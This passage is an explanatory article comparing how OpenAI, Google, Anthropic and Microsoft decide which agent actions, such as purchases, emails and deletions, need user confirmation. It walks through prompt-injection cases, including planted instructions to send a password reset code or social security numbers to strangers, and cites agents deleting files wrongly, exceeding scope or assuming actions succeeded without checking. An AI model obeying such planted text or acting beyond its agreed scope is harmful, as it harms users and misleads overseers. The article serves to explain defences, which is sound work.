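# Which AI Agent Actions Require the User's Confirmation, According to Developer Guidance

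## What it means for an AI agent to ask before acting

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it act as well as write. It can open web pages, fill in forms, send email, delete files and spend money on the user's behalf. Much of this happens through *computer use*, in which the agent operates a program by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Mistakes such as a wrong purchase are harder to undo than mistakes in text, so the companies that make agents publish rules on which actions need the user's explicit approval first. The main companies are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, described such approval as a standard way to limit agents' worst failures. Developers usually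 call an action that needs approval *consequential*, often without defining the word.

Consider an ordinary errand. A user tells an agent to book a $420 flight and let a colleague know. To finish the job, the agent has to:

1. log in to the user's airline account;
2. type the user's passport number into the booking form;
3. accept the fare conditions;
4. pay the $420;
5. email the itinerary to the colleague;
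6. delete the calendar entry for the old trip.

The request mentions only the flight and the colleague. The user would probably also expect the agent to log in, enter a passport number and accept some fare conditions, since almost any booking requires these steps. The user is less likely to expect a change to the calendar. The steps also differ in their effects, which include a charge on a card, a contract with an airline, a message in someone else's inbox and the removal of an appointment.

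### The agent's loop

The model never touches the airline's website. It produces text, and a separate program, usually called the application or the harness, does the clicking. Google sets out the exchange for Gemini in four steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current screen.
2. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at a given point, with a short statement of its purpose.
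3. The application carries out the action in the browser or on the desktop.
4. The application takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model.

The cycle then repeats from the second step until the task ends. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the corresponding page for Claude, calls this repetition the "agent loop".

Confirmation belongs after the model proposes an action and before the application carries it out. The gap between these steps is easy to overlook. In OpenAI's system, for instance, a request from the model is marked "completed" as soon as the model finishes writing it, before anything has happened on the screen. "The model's request to act is not user permission," OpenAI tells developers in its integration guide. Their application has to decide whether to execute the request, pause for approval or give the user control.

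Google builds the pause into the format of the exchange between the model and the application. An internal safety system can mark a proposed action as allowed, blocked or requiring confirmation. If confirmation is required, the application shows the user an explanation and waits. If the user agrees, the application performs the action and returns an acknowledgement to the model along with the result. If the user refuses, Google's sample code stops, while OpenAI's guide allows the task to continue as long as the application first tells the model what did and did not run. Otherwise, the model might base its next steps on a payment that never went through.

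The model can also be trained or instructed to pause by itself. Instead of proposing a click, it writes to the user and waits for a reply. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 and has since retired, worked this way. In one example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent drafts an email asking for a password reset, then checks with the user before sending it. To the user, this looks much the same as a check in the application, but only the application's check still works when the model fails to ask. This is presumably why OpenAI tells developers that instructions to the model complement software controls and "do not replace them".

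Claude and OpenAI's models can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human check to run it before each action, because a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn. The problem is greater when a model writes scripts, since one script can do many things. OpenAI wants the permission check inside the functions that the script calls. The screen can also change while the user is reading the question, so one of OpenAI's sample programs checks again, after approval, that the click will still land on the right control. That guards against a button that has moved, but a fare that had risen from $420 to $460 in the meantime would need a separate check.

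### What counts as confirmation

User confirmation is the user's explicit yes to a specific action, given before the agent carries it out. All three conditions matter.

Anthropic asks developers to explain the risks to users and obtain their consent before enabling computer use. But a user who has agreed to let an agent use a browser has not agreed to any particular purchase. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* is clearer about what approving a specific action involves. It lists what the user should check first: the website and recipient, the item or date, any change in price or account, and the action ChatGPT proposes.

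The user's presence does not count as explicit approval either. On sites such as email services, Operator had a "watch mode" that paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A user who stayed could see a mistake coming and step in, but the agent did not ask them first.

An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants, and requests confirmation to find out whether to go ahead with something already definite. "Do you want the morning flight or the evening one?" is a clarifying question, while "Shall I buy the 9:40 for $420?" is a request for confirmation. In practice, one message can do both. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, gives an example in which a user wants a business trip to London booked from start to finish. The model replies with its assumptions (non-stop flights if possible, three nights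 near Canary Wharf, at most $4,000 in total) and asks whether it should start making reservations. It is clarifying what the user meant and also seeking a go-ahead, before there is a particular flight to approve.

When an agent refuses an action, the user's approval does not change the outcome. Operator declined to order regulated chemicals, and OpenAI barred it from buying or selling stocks even if the user explicitly asked.

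In a hand-off, the agent stops and the user does the step themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for another product that the company has withdrawn, describes how this worked for logins. The agent paused, the user took over the browser and typed the password, and the product captured no screenshots while the user was in control. A hand-off can protect a secret in a way that confirmation cannot, because with confirmation the agent would still have typed the password. Google shows developers how to give Gemini a tool that returns control to the user when a step is unsafe or ambiguous.

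Review after the fact leaves the agent free to act and gives people a record to inspect later, so they might learn that it deleted the wrong calendar entry only after the entry is gone. Google recommends that applications log prompts, screenshots, the actions the model proposes and those the application executes. Shavit and colleagues favoured this kind of log because it can cover many more actions than approval can without slowing the agent much. They added that actions open only to later review should be easier to reverse.

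### What confirmation is meant to catch

Some errors begin when an agent misreads a request. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Shavit and colleagues imagined an agent that was supposed to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake but bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Asking before acting gives the user a chance to notice the misunderstanding, but only if the wording exposes it. A user who had just asked for a desktop cleanup would say yes to "I'm about to clean up your desktop, all right?" but probably not to "I'm about to delete 214 files."

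An agent can also understand the task and slip while carrying it out. Before OpenAI added safeguards to Operator, it ran the model on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient;
- two cases in which the agent wrongly removed email labels in bulk;
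- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date;
- the wrong item in a food delivery.

Operator was also bad at copying random-looking strings from the screen, which would include passport numbers. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so the rate of 13 in 100 is weak evidence about current agents. But the errors are ordinary, and Anthropic still warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result.

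The remaining danger is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file to make an agent act against its user's wishes. The help page for ChatGPT agent gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a hostile site. In the flight errand, the trick might be a line of text on a travel page with instructions to send the itinerary and passport number to a stranger.

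Training reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no defences, and in 23% after OpenAI's work on the model. Anthropic still writes on its current page that Claude follows commands it finds in content "in some circumstances", even against the user's instructions. Its classifiers (small models that sort content into types) scan each screenshot for likely injections and steer Claude to check whether an instruction came from the user.

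In an example from the *Operator System Card*, a user asked Operator to check their email, and the inbox held a message that addressed Operator by name and told it to take a survey. Operator told the user that there was an email "from you" with a survey "that you requested me to complete", and asked whether to proceed. Judging by that wording, the model had mistaken the email for the user's own request. Asking for confirmation stopped it from acting on that mistake. Because a model can confuse the two, the answer has to come from the user and not from the page. OpenAI's current help page *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that instructions from a website cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions.

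Asking for confirmation doesn't prevent harm that the user intends, because that user will approve the action. OpenAI treated harmful requests to Operator as a separate category of risk and relied on refusals, blocked websites and monitoring to address them.

### Where developers publish the rules

The rules are spread over four kinds of document, and they do not all carry the same weight.

A *behaviour specification* is a published document in which a developer says how its models should behave. OpenAI has the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic has its constitution for Claude. OpenAI trains its models towards the *Model Spec*. The *Model Spec* gives its passages on side effects, meaning the changes an agent causes in the world beyond its reply to the user, the highest level of authority, which no instruction from a developer or user can override. Even so, a rule in the document is better evidence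 of what OpenAI wants than of what an agent will do. OpenAI writes in it that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document partly a description and partly a target, usually zero to three months ahead of present behaviour. Training can lag behind a new rule, teach something that conflicts with it, or fail to cover an unusual case. The *Model Spec* also describes only the model, while the whole product has its own monitoring and settings.

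A *system card* is a developer's report on the safety testing and safeguards of a model or product at release. It usually includes test results, such as how often an agent asks for confirmation when it should. It is not binding, and it describes one system at one date. The card for Operator still exists, although the product has been discontinued.

Developer documentation is written for programmers who build products on a model. It has the most detailed lists of actions, but much of it is advice. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists human confirmation of decisions with real-world consequences among the precautions developers should "consider". OpenAI is firmer and writes that a finished system "must enforce" its rules for particular actions. In either case, the developer can leave out the confirmation request or answer it for the user. These pages also change without much notice, though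 their substance can stay the same when the text changes. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an edition of its guide from the time of GPT-5.4, has the same lists of actions as the current guidance, whose sample code runs on GPT-6.2 models.

Product help pages tell customers how a particular product currently works, in cautious language. According to its help page, ChatGPT's cloud browser "is designed to ask for confirmation" before certain actions, which describes the design but doesn't guarantee the behavior. The page for ChatGPT agent warned more directly that its safeguards "don't eliminate all risks". A product can also be more restrictive than the guidance for its underlying model because it lacks an ability. At launch, the cloud browser does not sign in to websites or complete payments, so the flight errand would end at the airline's login page, before any step that might need approval.

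## General tests for when an agent should stop and ask

Nobody can list everything an agent might do on a computer, so developers start with general tests. Most of these concern either how much damage a mistaken action could do or whether the user agreed to the action. In the flight errand, paying $420 could do real damage if the date is wrong, though the user clearly asked for a booking. Deleting the calendar entry for the old trip would do little damage, but the user never mentioned it.

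### Severity and ease of reversal

OpenAI's policy for Operator, set out in its January 2025 system card, was based on how much harm an outcome could do to the user or other people and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI applied these criteria to both tasks (the user's goals, such as buying a pair of shoes) and actions (the steps towards a goal, such as searching for shoes and placing the order). Because a harmless task can contain a risky step, this distinction lets the agent search for shoes without asking and stop just before it places the order. OpenAI matched the safeguard to the risk, requiring confirmation for steps such as purchases and outright refusal of some tasks.

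Microsoft's test for Fara-7B, a small computer-use model released in November 2025, depends almost entirely on whether an action can be reversed. The company defined a *critical point* as any situation that requires the user's personal data or consent before an irreversible action, such as sending an email or completing a financial transaction. The model should stop there and ask. The definition is partly circular, because it tells an agent to ask for consent when consent is required. The useful criteria are personal data and irreversibility, and neither takes into account how much harm an action could do.

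Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more attention to the drawbacks of asking. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long autonomous task, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as posting a question and carrying on with something else, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. The constitution urges special caution about potentially destructive actions, because mistakes in autonomous work can spread further. Anthropic thinks the moment before such an action is generally when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

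The delay caused by asking varies. A question that takes five seconds to answer at noon could leave the agent idle until morning if it comes up at 3 a.m. The agent should probably choose between two file names itself and note the choice, but it should wait for an answer before deleting a customer database. "Destructive" is narrower than "irreversible", because sending a thank-you note can't be undone but destroys nothing.

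### From clarifying questions to a scope of autonomy

The *Model Spec* began mainly as guidance for conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the first draft, comes closest to a rule on confirmation in a default called "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". The default applies when a person is talking to the model live and the request is markedly unclear. In the example, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, and the better reply asks about shared memories before drafting anything, although a draft based on a wrong guess would have taken the user only a minute to read.

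By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) had extended its guidance to actions. Models should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model can suggest ways to approach that person but must never message them on its own initiative. For other unclear requests, a "safe guess" with stated assumptions could be enough. The document's chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, still had no section on side effects or on how far an agent may act alone.

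The October 2025 edition has a section on each. In February, the model could pursue goals "directly stated or implied" by its instructions, but by October OpenAI had also replaced "implied" with the stricter "logically dictated". For example, a request to book a replacement flight arguably implies removing the old trip from the calendar, but doesn't logically dictate it.

OpenAI accepts that an agent must sometimes act without asking, because confirming every step would often be impractical. The agent's actions are limited by a *scope of autonomy* that it and the user both understand. This scope covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user will accept (money, time, access to data) and the points at which the agent must pause. Sometimes the product sets the scope. For example, a programmer who selects "auto-apply code" agrees to have changes appear directly in the editor.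 For a complex job, the agent can propose a scope, as a consulting firm would.

OpenAI recommends a semi-structured record, which software can check and enforce. With OpenAI's suggested fields, a record for the flight errand might look like this:

- `allowed_tools`: browser, email
- `max_cost`: $420
- `latest_time`: 6 p.m. today
- `tool_constraints`: send the itinerary to the colleague and nobody else
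- `additional_details`: leave the calendar alone

A fare of $460 is now outside the scope, and so is the calendar entry. The agent must ask the user about either, even if going ahead seems to be in the user's best interest. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, so the agent must stop at 6 p.m. and do nothing until the user confirms a new scope. Some activities, including hacking, deception, acquiring resources and starting sub-agents (agents that take over part of the work), are off limits unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises them. Any sub-agents must work within the same scope and obey any later order to stop.

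A good scope is narrow, but it also settles the most important uncertainties early so that the agent needn't keep interrupting. This is why the model in the London trip example asked a question even after the user told it to "go ahead and book everything". The user hadn't named a budget, so the instruction left open whether the trip should cost $1,500 or $15,000.

For doubts that come up later, OpenAI describes three situations in which the agent should lean towards asking before any potentially costly action:

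- an instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want;
- the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not";
- it is unclear where an instruction came from.

In one example where an instruction's origin is unclear, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to the team. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The model drafts the summary, points out the odd request and doesn't forward anything unless the user asks for it again. To balance this caution, OpenAI has the model generally assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, which should spare them trivial questions.

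### Side effects, and alternatives to asking

OpenAI's examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files, expanding permissions and delegating to another agent. They also include generating tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, because this uses the user's time and money. A side effect therefore can't be enough on its own to require a question, because an agent would then have to ask before writing any text.

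OpenAI wants agents to prevent "bad surprises", which it describes as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" from actions that the user might not have meant to allow. This description combines several tests, since an outcome can be unexpected but not durable, like a browser tab left open, or durable but not negative, like a receipt filed in the right folder. The agent should also keep its actions in proportion to the task and minimize disruption to the user and other people.

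The best response to a risky action is often to change it. OpenAI prefers steps that are easy to reverse, especially those the agent can reverse by itself without leaving work for the user. Before an irreversible step, the agent can make a backup or try a dry run, and afterwards it can record what it did and how to undo it.

In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. The model offers to show a list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive the promotional emails so the user can recover them. Although the user explicitly requested both actions, the model checks first because it might pick the wrong messages and a mistake could be hard to undo.

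In another example, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit and gives the model their income and social security number. The model finds a page that promises instant verification if it puts both figures into a web address. Opening that address would give the social security number to an unknown site, and nobody could take it back, even though opening an address looks like reading. The model rightly looks for a better source instead of opening the address or asking the user to approve it. Asking would have shifted the job of spotting a bad website onto someone who only wanted a tax answer.

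In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes the guidance on side effects as a rubric for grey areas, without "a single mechanical rule". The agent must balance this guidance against finishing the task quickly and effectively, so two careful agents could follow the same text and disagree about whether to ask.

### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI published a new edition of the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new edition's guidance on side effects is longer than before, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

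The section also no longer has the highest level of authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's list of changes, which makes it a "user-level principle". Users and developers can override principles at that level explicitly, but not through a hint or an inferred preference. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also cites an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That seems right for a user who tells an agent to permanently delete old emails, since users could always agree to a wide scope. The change may matter more for developers, who can now switch off a default that was once fixed.

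Mowshowitz quotes one related rule that does keep the highest authority, root level. Under it, an agent should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that wrongly suspected a test might make a real payment without asking first. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects, when the direct effects of an action must be real too. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, a model that meets an obstacle should consider what the stakes would be if the situation were real.

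The new edition also has more guidance on requests that the user might not endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz reports that the model should check with the user when it expects this. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model may ask "are you sure?", but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has made, for example by leaving the email in the drafts folder without telling the user.

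Another example, from Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. The change makes the payment more likely to reach the wrong person, which is enough to justify asking even if the payment is no larger or harder to reverse than last month's.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have more than enough reasons pointing to the same answer, so they teach little about difficult cases. This complaint seems to apply to the bank example, because changed account details are a familiar sign of invoice fraud. A bill with the usual account details but an amount 15% higher than last month's would be a harder case.

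### Where the tests disagree

Five separate tests run through these texts:

- **Reversibility:** can anyone undo the effects?
- **Severity:** how bad would a mistake be?
- **Effect on other people:** does the action reach anyone besides the user?
- **Departure from the request:** did the user ask for this, or at least clearly allow it?
- **Uncertainty about intent:** does the agent know what the user meant?

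Departing from a request can look like being uncertain about what it covers. Deleting the old calendar entry departs from a request whose meaning is clear, whereas deleting files after "clean up my desktop" may fall within the request, depending on what the user meant.

Each developer combines the tests differently. Microsoft's critical point depends mostly on reversibility. OpenAI's policy for Operator added severity, including harm to others, and the *Model Spec* covers all five. Anthropic lists severity, reversibility and the number of people affected among the things Claude should weigh when an action could cause harm. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions that nobody instructed it to take.

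The tests agree on many actions. Under nearly all the tests, an agent should stop and ask before wiring a large sum to a stranger without instructions to do so. The table shows some everyday actions on which the tests disagree.

| Action | Easy to undo? | Harm if wrong | Reaches others? | Part of the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a two-line thank-you email the user dictated | No | Trivial | Yes | Yes |
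| Set a medication reminder | Yes, if someone notices | Possibly serious | No | Yes |
| Delete the calendar entry for the old trip | Usually | Small | No | No |
| Move a meeting with twelve guests, as asked | On the screen, yes | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Buy a refundable $440 ticket when the limit is $420 | Yes | Small | No | No |

Sending a thank-you email is irreversible, so it counts as a critical point under Microsoft's definition, though a test based only on severity wouldn't require confirmation. A medication reminder with the wrong date takes seconds to correct, but a user who trusts it may miss a dose. When OpenAI sorted Operator's early errors, it put one such reminder with those that were harder to undo *or* possibly severe. A rule that required both would not have covered it.

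The agent also has to apply these tests before it knows about any error, since it wouldn't knowingly choose the wrong date. It should therefore consider how bad a mistake in a medication reminder could be.

Moving the meeting is harder to undo than the software makes it look. The agent can return the appointment to its old slot with one click, but by then twelve people have received a notification, and some may have moved other appointments to make room.

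In the ticket example, avoiding harm and respecting the request can lead to different decisions. A refundable fare at $440 may well be safer for the user than a non-refundable one at $420, so an agent that considered only severity and reversibility might buy it without asking. Under OpenAI's rule on scope, the agent has to ask about the extra $20 because the user set the limit. This strictness is sensible, since a limit has little effect if the agent may exceed it whenever it judges the result to be better.

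### What makes an action reversible

Whether someone can undo an action depends on how much time they have, how much money or effort undoing it takes, and whether they notice in time. All three vary within a single type of action. A deleted file may stay in a recycle bin for thirty days and then disappear. An airline may refund a ticket in full today, charge a fee tomorrow and refuse a refund next week. Restoring one email label takes a moment, but restoring hundreds can take an afternoon.

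Developers' definitions are most likely to leave out the condition that the user notices the mistake. A user can see that a food order is wrong when it arrives, but gets no sign that a reminder has the wrong date until the right date has passed. Agents make this problem worse because users delegate tasks precisely so they can stop watching them.

A small calculation shows how these conditions fit together with severity. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *q* the chance that someone notices in time, *u* the cost of undoing it and *h* the harm if it stands. The expected loss from acting without asking is then:

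*p* × (*q* × *u* + (1 − *q*) × *h*)

Suppose an agent gets one action in fifty wrong. A botched thank-you email can't be undone, so *q* is zero, but the embarrassment does perhaps $1 of harm. The expected loss is two cents. For the medication reminder, suppose a correction costs ten cents of the user's time, a missed dose does $5,000 of harm, and the user notices nine errors in ten. The expected loss is about $10. If the user noticed 99 errors in 100, it would fall to about $1.

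These figures are invented, but the comparison holds over a wide range of values. If the attention needed to answer a question is worth 20 cents, the agent should send the email and ask about the reminder. The calculation slightly overstates the value of asking, since a user who reads the question carelessly may approve the wrong date anyway. It resembles OpenAI's instruction that agents with unclear goals should minimise "expected irreversible costs", which depend on both the likelihood and the consequences of a misunderstanding.

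The alternatives to asking reduce risk in different ways. A dry run makes an error less likely, a backup makes one easier to undo, and a clear record of the agent's actions makes someone more likely to notice one in time. For the medication reminder, a backup would achieve almost nothing, because the date is already easy to correct. A message that reads "Reminder set for Tuesday 14 July" would help much more, if the user sees it before Tuesday.

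## Rules for purchases, payments, messages and posts

General tests leave many cases open, so developers also publish lists of specific actions that need confirmation. Almost all of these lists include spending money and writing to people in the user's name. OpenAI and Google both tell programmers that an agent should ask before doing either. Consumer products differ more, especially over money. ChatGPT can pay for the $420 flight after asking the user. Gemini in Chrome, the agent in Google's browser, leaves the final click to the user. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, isn't allowed to buy anything.

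The table compares the rules as of late 2026. "Ask" means the agent requests confirmation and then acts. "User" means the user performs the final step.

| Guidance or product | Purchase | Bank transfer | Stock trade | Email or message | Public post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guide for developers | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| ChatGPT's browsers | Ask | Unclear | Unclear | Ask | Unclear |
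| Google's guidance for developers | Ask or block | Ask or block | Ask or block | Ask | Ask |
| Gemini in Chrome | User | User | User | Ask | User |
| Claude in Chrome | Off limits | Off limits | Off limits | Depends on the mode | Depends on the mode |
| Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser | Ask for supervision | User watches or takes over | Unclear | Ask for supervision | Unclear |

### What OpenAI and Google tell developers

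OpenAI has three relevant entries in its computer-use guide, all in the group of actions that an agent must confirm immediately beforehand:

- confirming financial transactions;
- subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing from them;
- sending, posting, submitting "or otherwise representing the user to a third party".

The entry on financial transactions covers bank transfers and share orders as well as shopping, and OpenAI makes no exception for small amounts. The entry on representing the user applies to email, job applications, restaurant reviews and replies to wedding invitations. Notifications are an odd inclusion. A user can usually turn them off again in a few seconds, so a test based on severity or reversibility would probably let the agent proceed without confirmation.

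Google divides its rules between two layers, one of which is the safety system that checks each action Gemini proposes. Its `FINANCIAL_TRANSACTIONS` policy covers payments, retail checkout and regulated goods, and it "blocks or triggers confirmation". Google doesn't say which purchases are blocked and which require confirmation, so developers have to prepare for both. The `COMMUNICATION_TOOL` policy restricts the agent from sending emails, chat messages or drafts on its own.

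The other layer is a sample instruction that developers can adapt and give to the model. It requires the user's explicit permission before any of these actions:

- completing any purchase;
- managing or moving money, for example through transfers and payments;
- buying regulated goods or gambling;
- sending emails;
- sending messages on any platform, including social media and chat apps;
- posting on social media or forums.

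Under this instruction, an agent may place a bet or order a regulated product once the user agrees, unless the safety system blocks the action. In OpenAI's tests, however, Operator refused 97% of requests involving transactions in regulated goods.

Google's sample also has the agent ask the user before impersonating someone, such as by posting under another person's name. Confirmation seems to be the wrong safeguard here, because the user can't consent on behalf of the person being impersonated. OpenAI's rules for Operator barred users from impersonating anyone without that person's consent or a legal right to do so.

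Developers can switch off some of Google's policies. For example, an online shop testing its own checkout might not want to confirm every dummy order. Google warns that the model may still request confirmation, and tells developers to handle those requests whatever settings they choose.

### How consumer products handle spending

ChatGPT's cloud browser no longer has the restrictions it had at launch on signing in to websites and making payments. OpenAI now has ChatGPT ask the user in the chat before any action that could be hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or other commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment.

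The user will still have to complete some transactions, because a website may block automated browsers, a payment step may not work, or ChatGPT may restrict the action. OpenAI also tells users never to paste payment details into the conversation. So to pay for the flight, the agent would presumably need a card already saved in the airline account, or the user would have to take over the browser and type the card number.

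OpenAI also has the agent ask the user before making a purchase in the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app. Updating a shopping cart is an ordinary task that users can give the agent, so it asks before buying an item and not when adding one to the cart.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's first attempt to make shopping through ChatGPT easier, Instant Checkout, was prone to errors, and few merchants adopted it because of the fee OpenAI charged them. OpenAI retired it in March 2026. In June, Visa announced a partnership that lets users link their cards to ChatGPT and helps merchants accept purchases that agents initiate. When people shop for themselves, they pause to find a card and type its number. If agents make that step unnecessary, the confirmation request may be the only time the user looks at the price.

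Google leaves the last step of a purchase to the user. When the company launched *auto browse*, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, its announcement, *The new era of browsing*, said that for purchases and social media posts the agent would either ask for confirmation or have the user complete the task. 9to5Google (2026) reported that in practice the user had to press the buy or post button personally. Google's current help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists finalising financial transactions among the steps that Gemini may ask the user to take over.

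On the same page, Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without the user's permission or put the wrong quantity of an item in the cart. It also holds users responsible for unexpected purchases. If software blocked the agent from pressing a buy button, Google would not need to warn about purchases made without permission. The hand-off therefore probably depends, at least in part, on Gemini recognising that a button will spend money. This is harder when the button reads "Continue" on a site that already has the user's card than when it reads "Buy now".

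Microsoft's wording is the loosest. *Browse with Copilot* says that Copilot will ask for users' "attention and supervision" when it buys an item or books a reservation. If the task needs payment details, the user can take control of the tab and enter them. On higher-risk sites such as banks, Copilot asks the user to monitor the work or take control. Supervision, like Operator's watch mode, falls short of explicit approval.

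The strictest rule is in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which prohibits Claude from making purchases, financial transactions or trades, whatever permissions the user has granted. Claude also may not handle sensitive credit card data. It can compare fares, for example, but the user has to buy the ticket.

Anthropic's other safety pages are harder to reconcile with this ban. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists stock trading but not shopping among prohibited actions, and says users remain responsible for purchases. *Use Claude Cowork safely* covers Cowork, a product in which Claude works through longer tasks using files, apps and the browser. It advises users to approve each action manually when mistakes would be hard to undo, as with purchases, and not to schedule tasks that buy things. This advice would be unnecessary if Claude could never buy anything. One possible explanation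 is that the ban covers the browser, while Cowork can also act through connected apps.

The restriction is less strict when Claude operates the whole desktop through computer use. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says Claude is "trained to avoid" transferring funds and trading shares, but Anthropic warns that it may occasionally do so anyway. Investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps are blocked by default. Ordinary banking apps aren't on that list, so Anthropic recommends that users deny Claude access to them.

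### From refusal to confirmation, and back

In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator bought groceries and event tickets after asking the user, but it refused banking transactions and stock trades. OpenAI described the refusals as a precaution while the technology was at an early stage. The company's examples of mistakes show why it treated purchases and financial transactions differently. Ordering the wrong shoes would inconvenience the user, while sending a large transfer to the wrong party would be a severe error. On a set of artificial test cases, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to turn down.

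OpenAI kept this division in ChatGPT agent, which it released later in 2025. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reported that the agent asked for confirmation before making purchases or sending emails, but OpenAI had trained it to refuse "high-risk tasks such as bank transfers".

The current guide for developers no longer separates purchases from transfers and trades. It classes all three as financial transactions, which the agent can carry out once the user confirms. Under Google's sample instruction, an agent that moves money likewise fills in the recipient and the amount, then asks the user before the final click. The published guidance therefore now allows a company building a payments assistant on either developer's models to let it transfer money, though Google's safety system might still block a particular transfer.

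For ChatGPT itself, the evidence of a change is weaker. OpenAI's help pages for the cloud and desktop browsers mention bookings, payments and purchases, but not transfers or trades. A transfer would fit the general description of a financial commitment, which suggests that ChatGPT would ask first, but it would also fit OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT may restrict some actions. When OpenAI let users connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT in May 2026, the model could view balances and debts but not make transactions, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*.

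Among current consumer products, ChatGPT makes purchases and payments after the user confirms, Copilot buys things under the user's supervision, and Gemini in Chrome prepares the transaction for the user to finish. None of the four companies promises that its browser agent will transfer money between bank accounts or trade shares once the user confirms.

Anthropic, by contrast, tightened its rules on purchases. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that during the extension's trial in 2025, users had to confirm purchases and publishing, and financial sites were blocked. By August 2026, Anthropic had banned purchases in every mode. It has since loosened its rule on financial sites, and Claude now asks for permission before opening one.

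Prompt injection may have been one reason for the ban, since an attacker could hijack an agent and use it to spend the user's money. In the pilot, Claude without safeguards carried out the attacker's instructions 23.6% of the time across 123 scenarios. Anthropic now reports a rate below 0.08% in its own testing with safeguards on. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is inexact, but the danger has clearly fallen a long way and Anthropic has not lifted the ban. Ordinary mistakes and disputes over who pays for them may be equally important reasons for it.

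### Messages and posts in consumer products

Products from companies other than Anthropic handle messages much as the developer guidance does. ChatGPT's desktop browser asks before sending messages, and Gemini in Chrome asks before sending communications, submitting web forms or scheduling events. Copilot asks for the user's attention when it sends an email.

Different rules apply when ChatGPT sends email through a connected app instead of a browser. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives emails, messages, comments, invitations and purchases as examples of actions that may need additional review. For some apps, however, the user can choose a setting that lets ChatGPT perform all supported actions without further approval. ChatGPT could then send an email through the app without asking, even if it would ask before sending the same email in the browser.

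When Claude asks for approval depends on which of three modes the user has chosen. Under "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action, including sending a message. Under "Automatically approve", the default in the Cowork side panel, Claude checks each action for safety and pauses only when needed. Under "Skip all approvals", it doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic lists a few actions that need explicit permission in every mode, such as permanent deletions. The list doesn't include sending a message or publishing a post, although users had to confirm posts during the pilot.

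Anthropic advises users to closely supervise work that involves "messages sent as you", or to switch to manual approval. To follow this advice, users must predict whether a task will include a message. Someone who asks Claude to "sort out the meeting with Priya" may not have decided whether that involves writing to Priya.

An automatic safety check is meant to detect problems such as data theft and prompt injection, which are Anthropic's examples. A polite email that accepts a meeting at a time the user can't make contains neither, and only the user knows about the conflict.

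### Drafts, subscriptions and other edge cases

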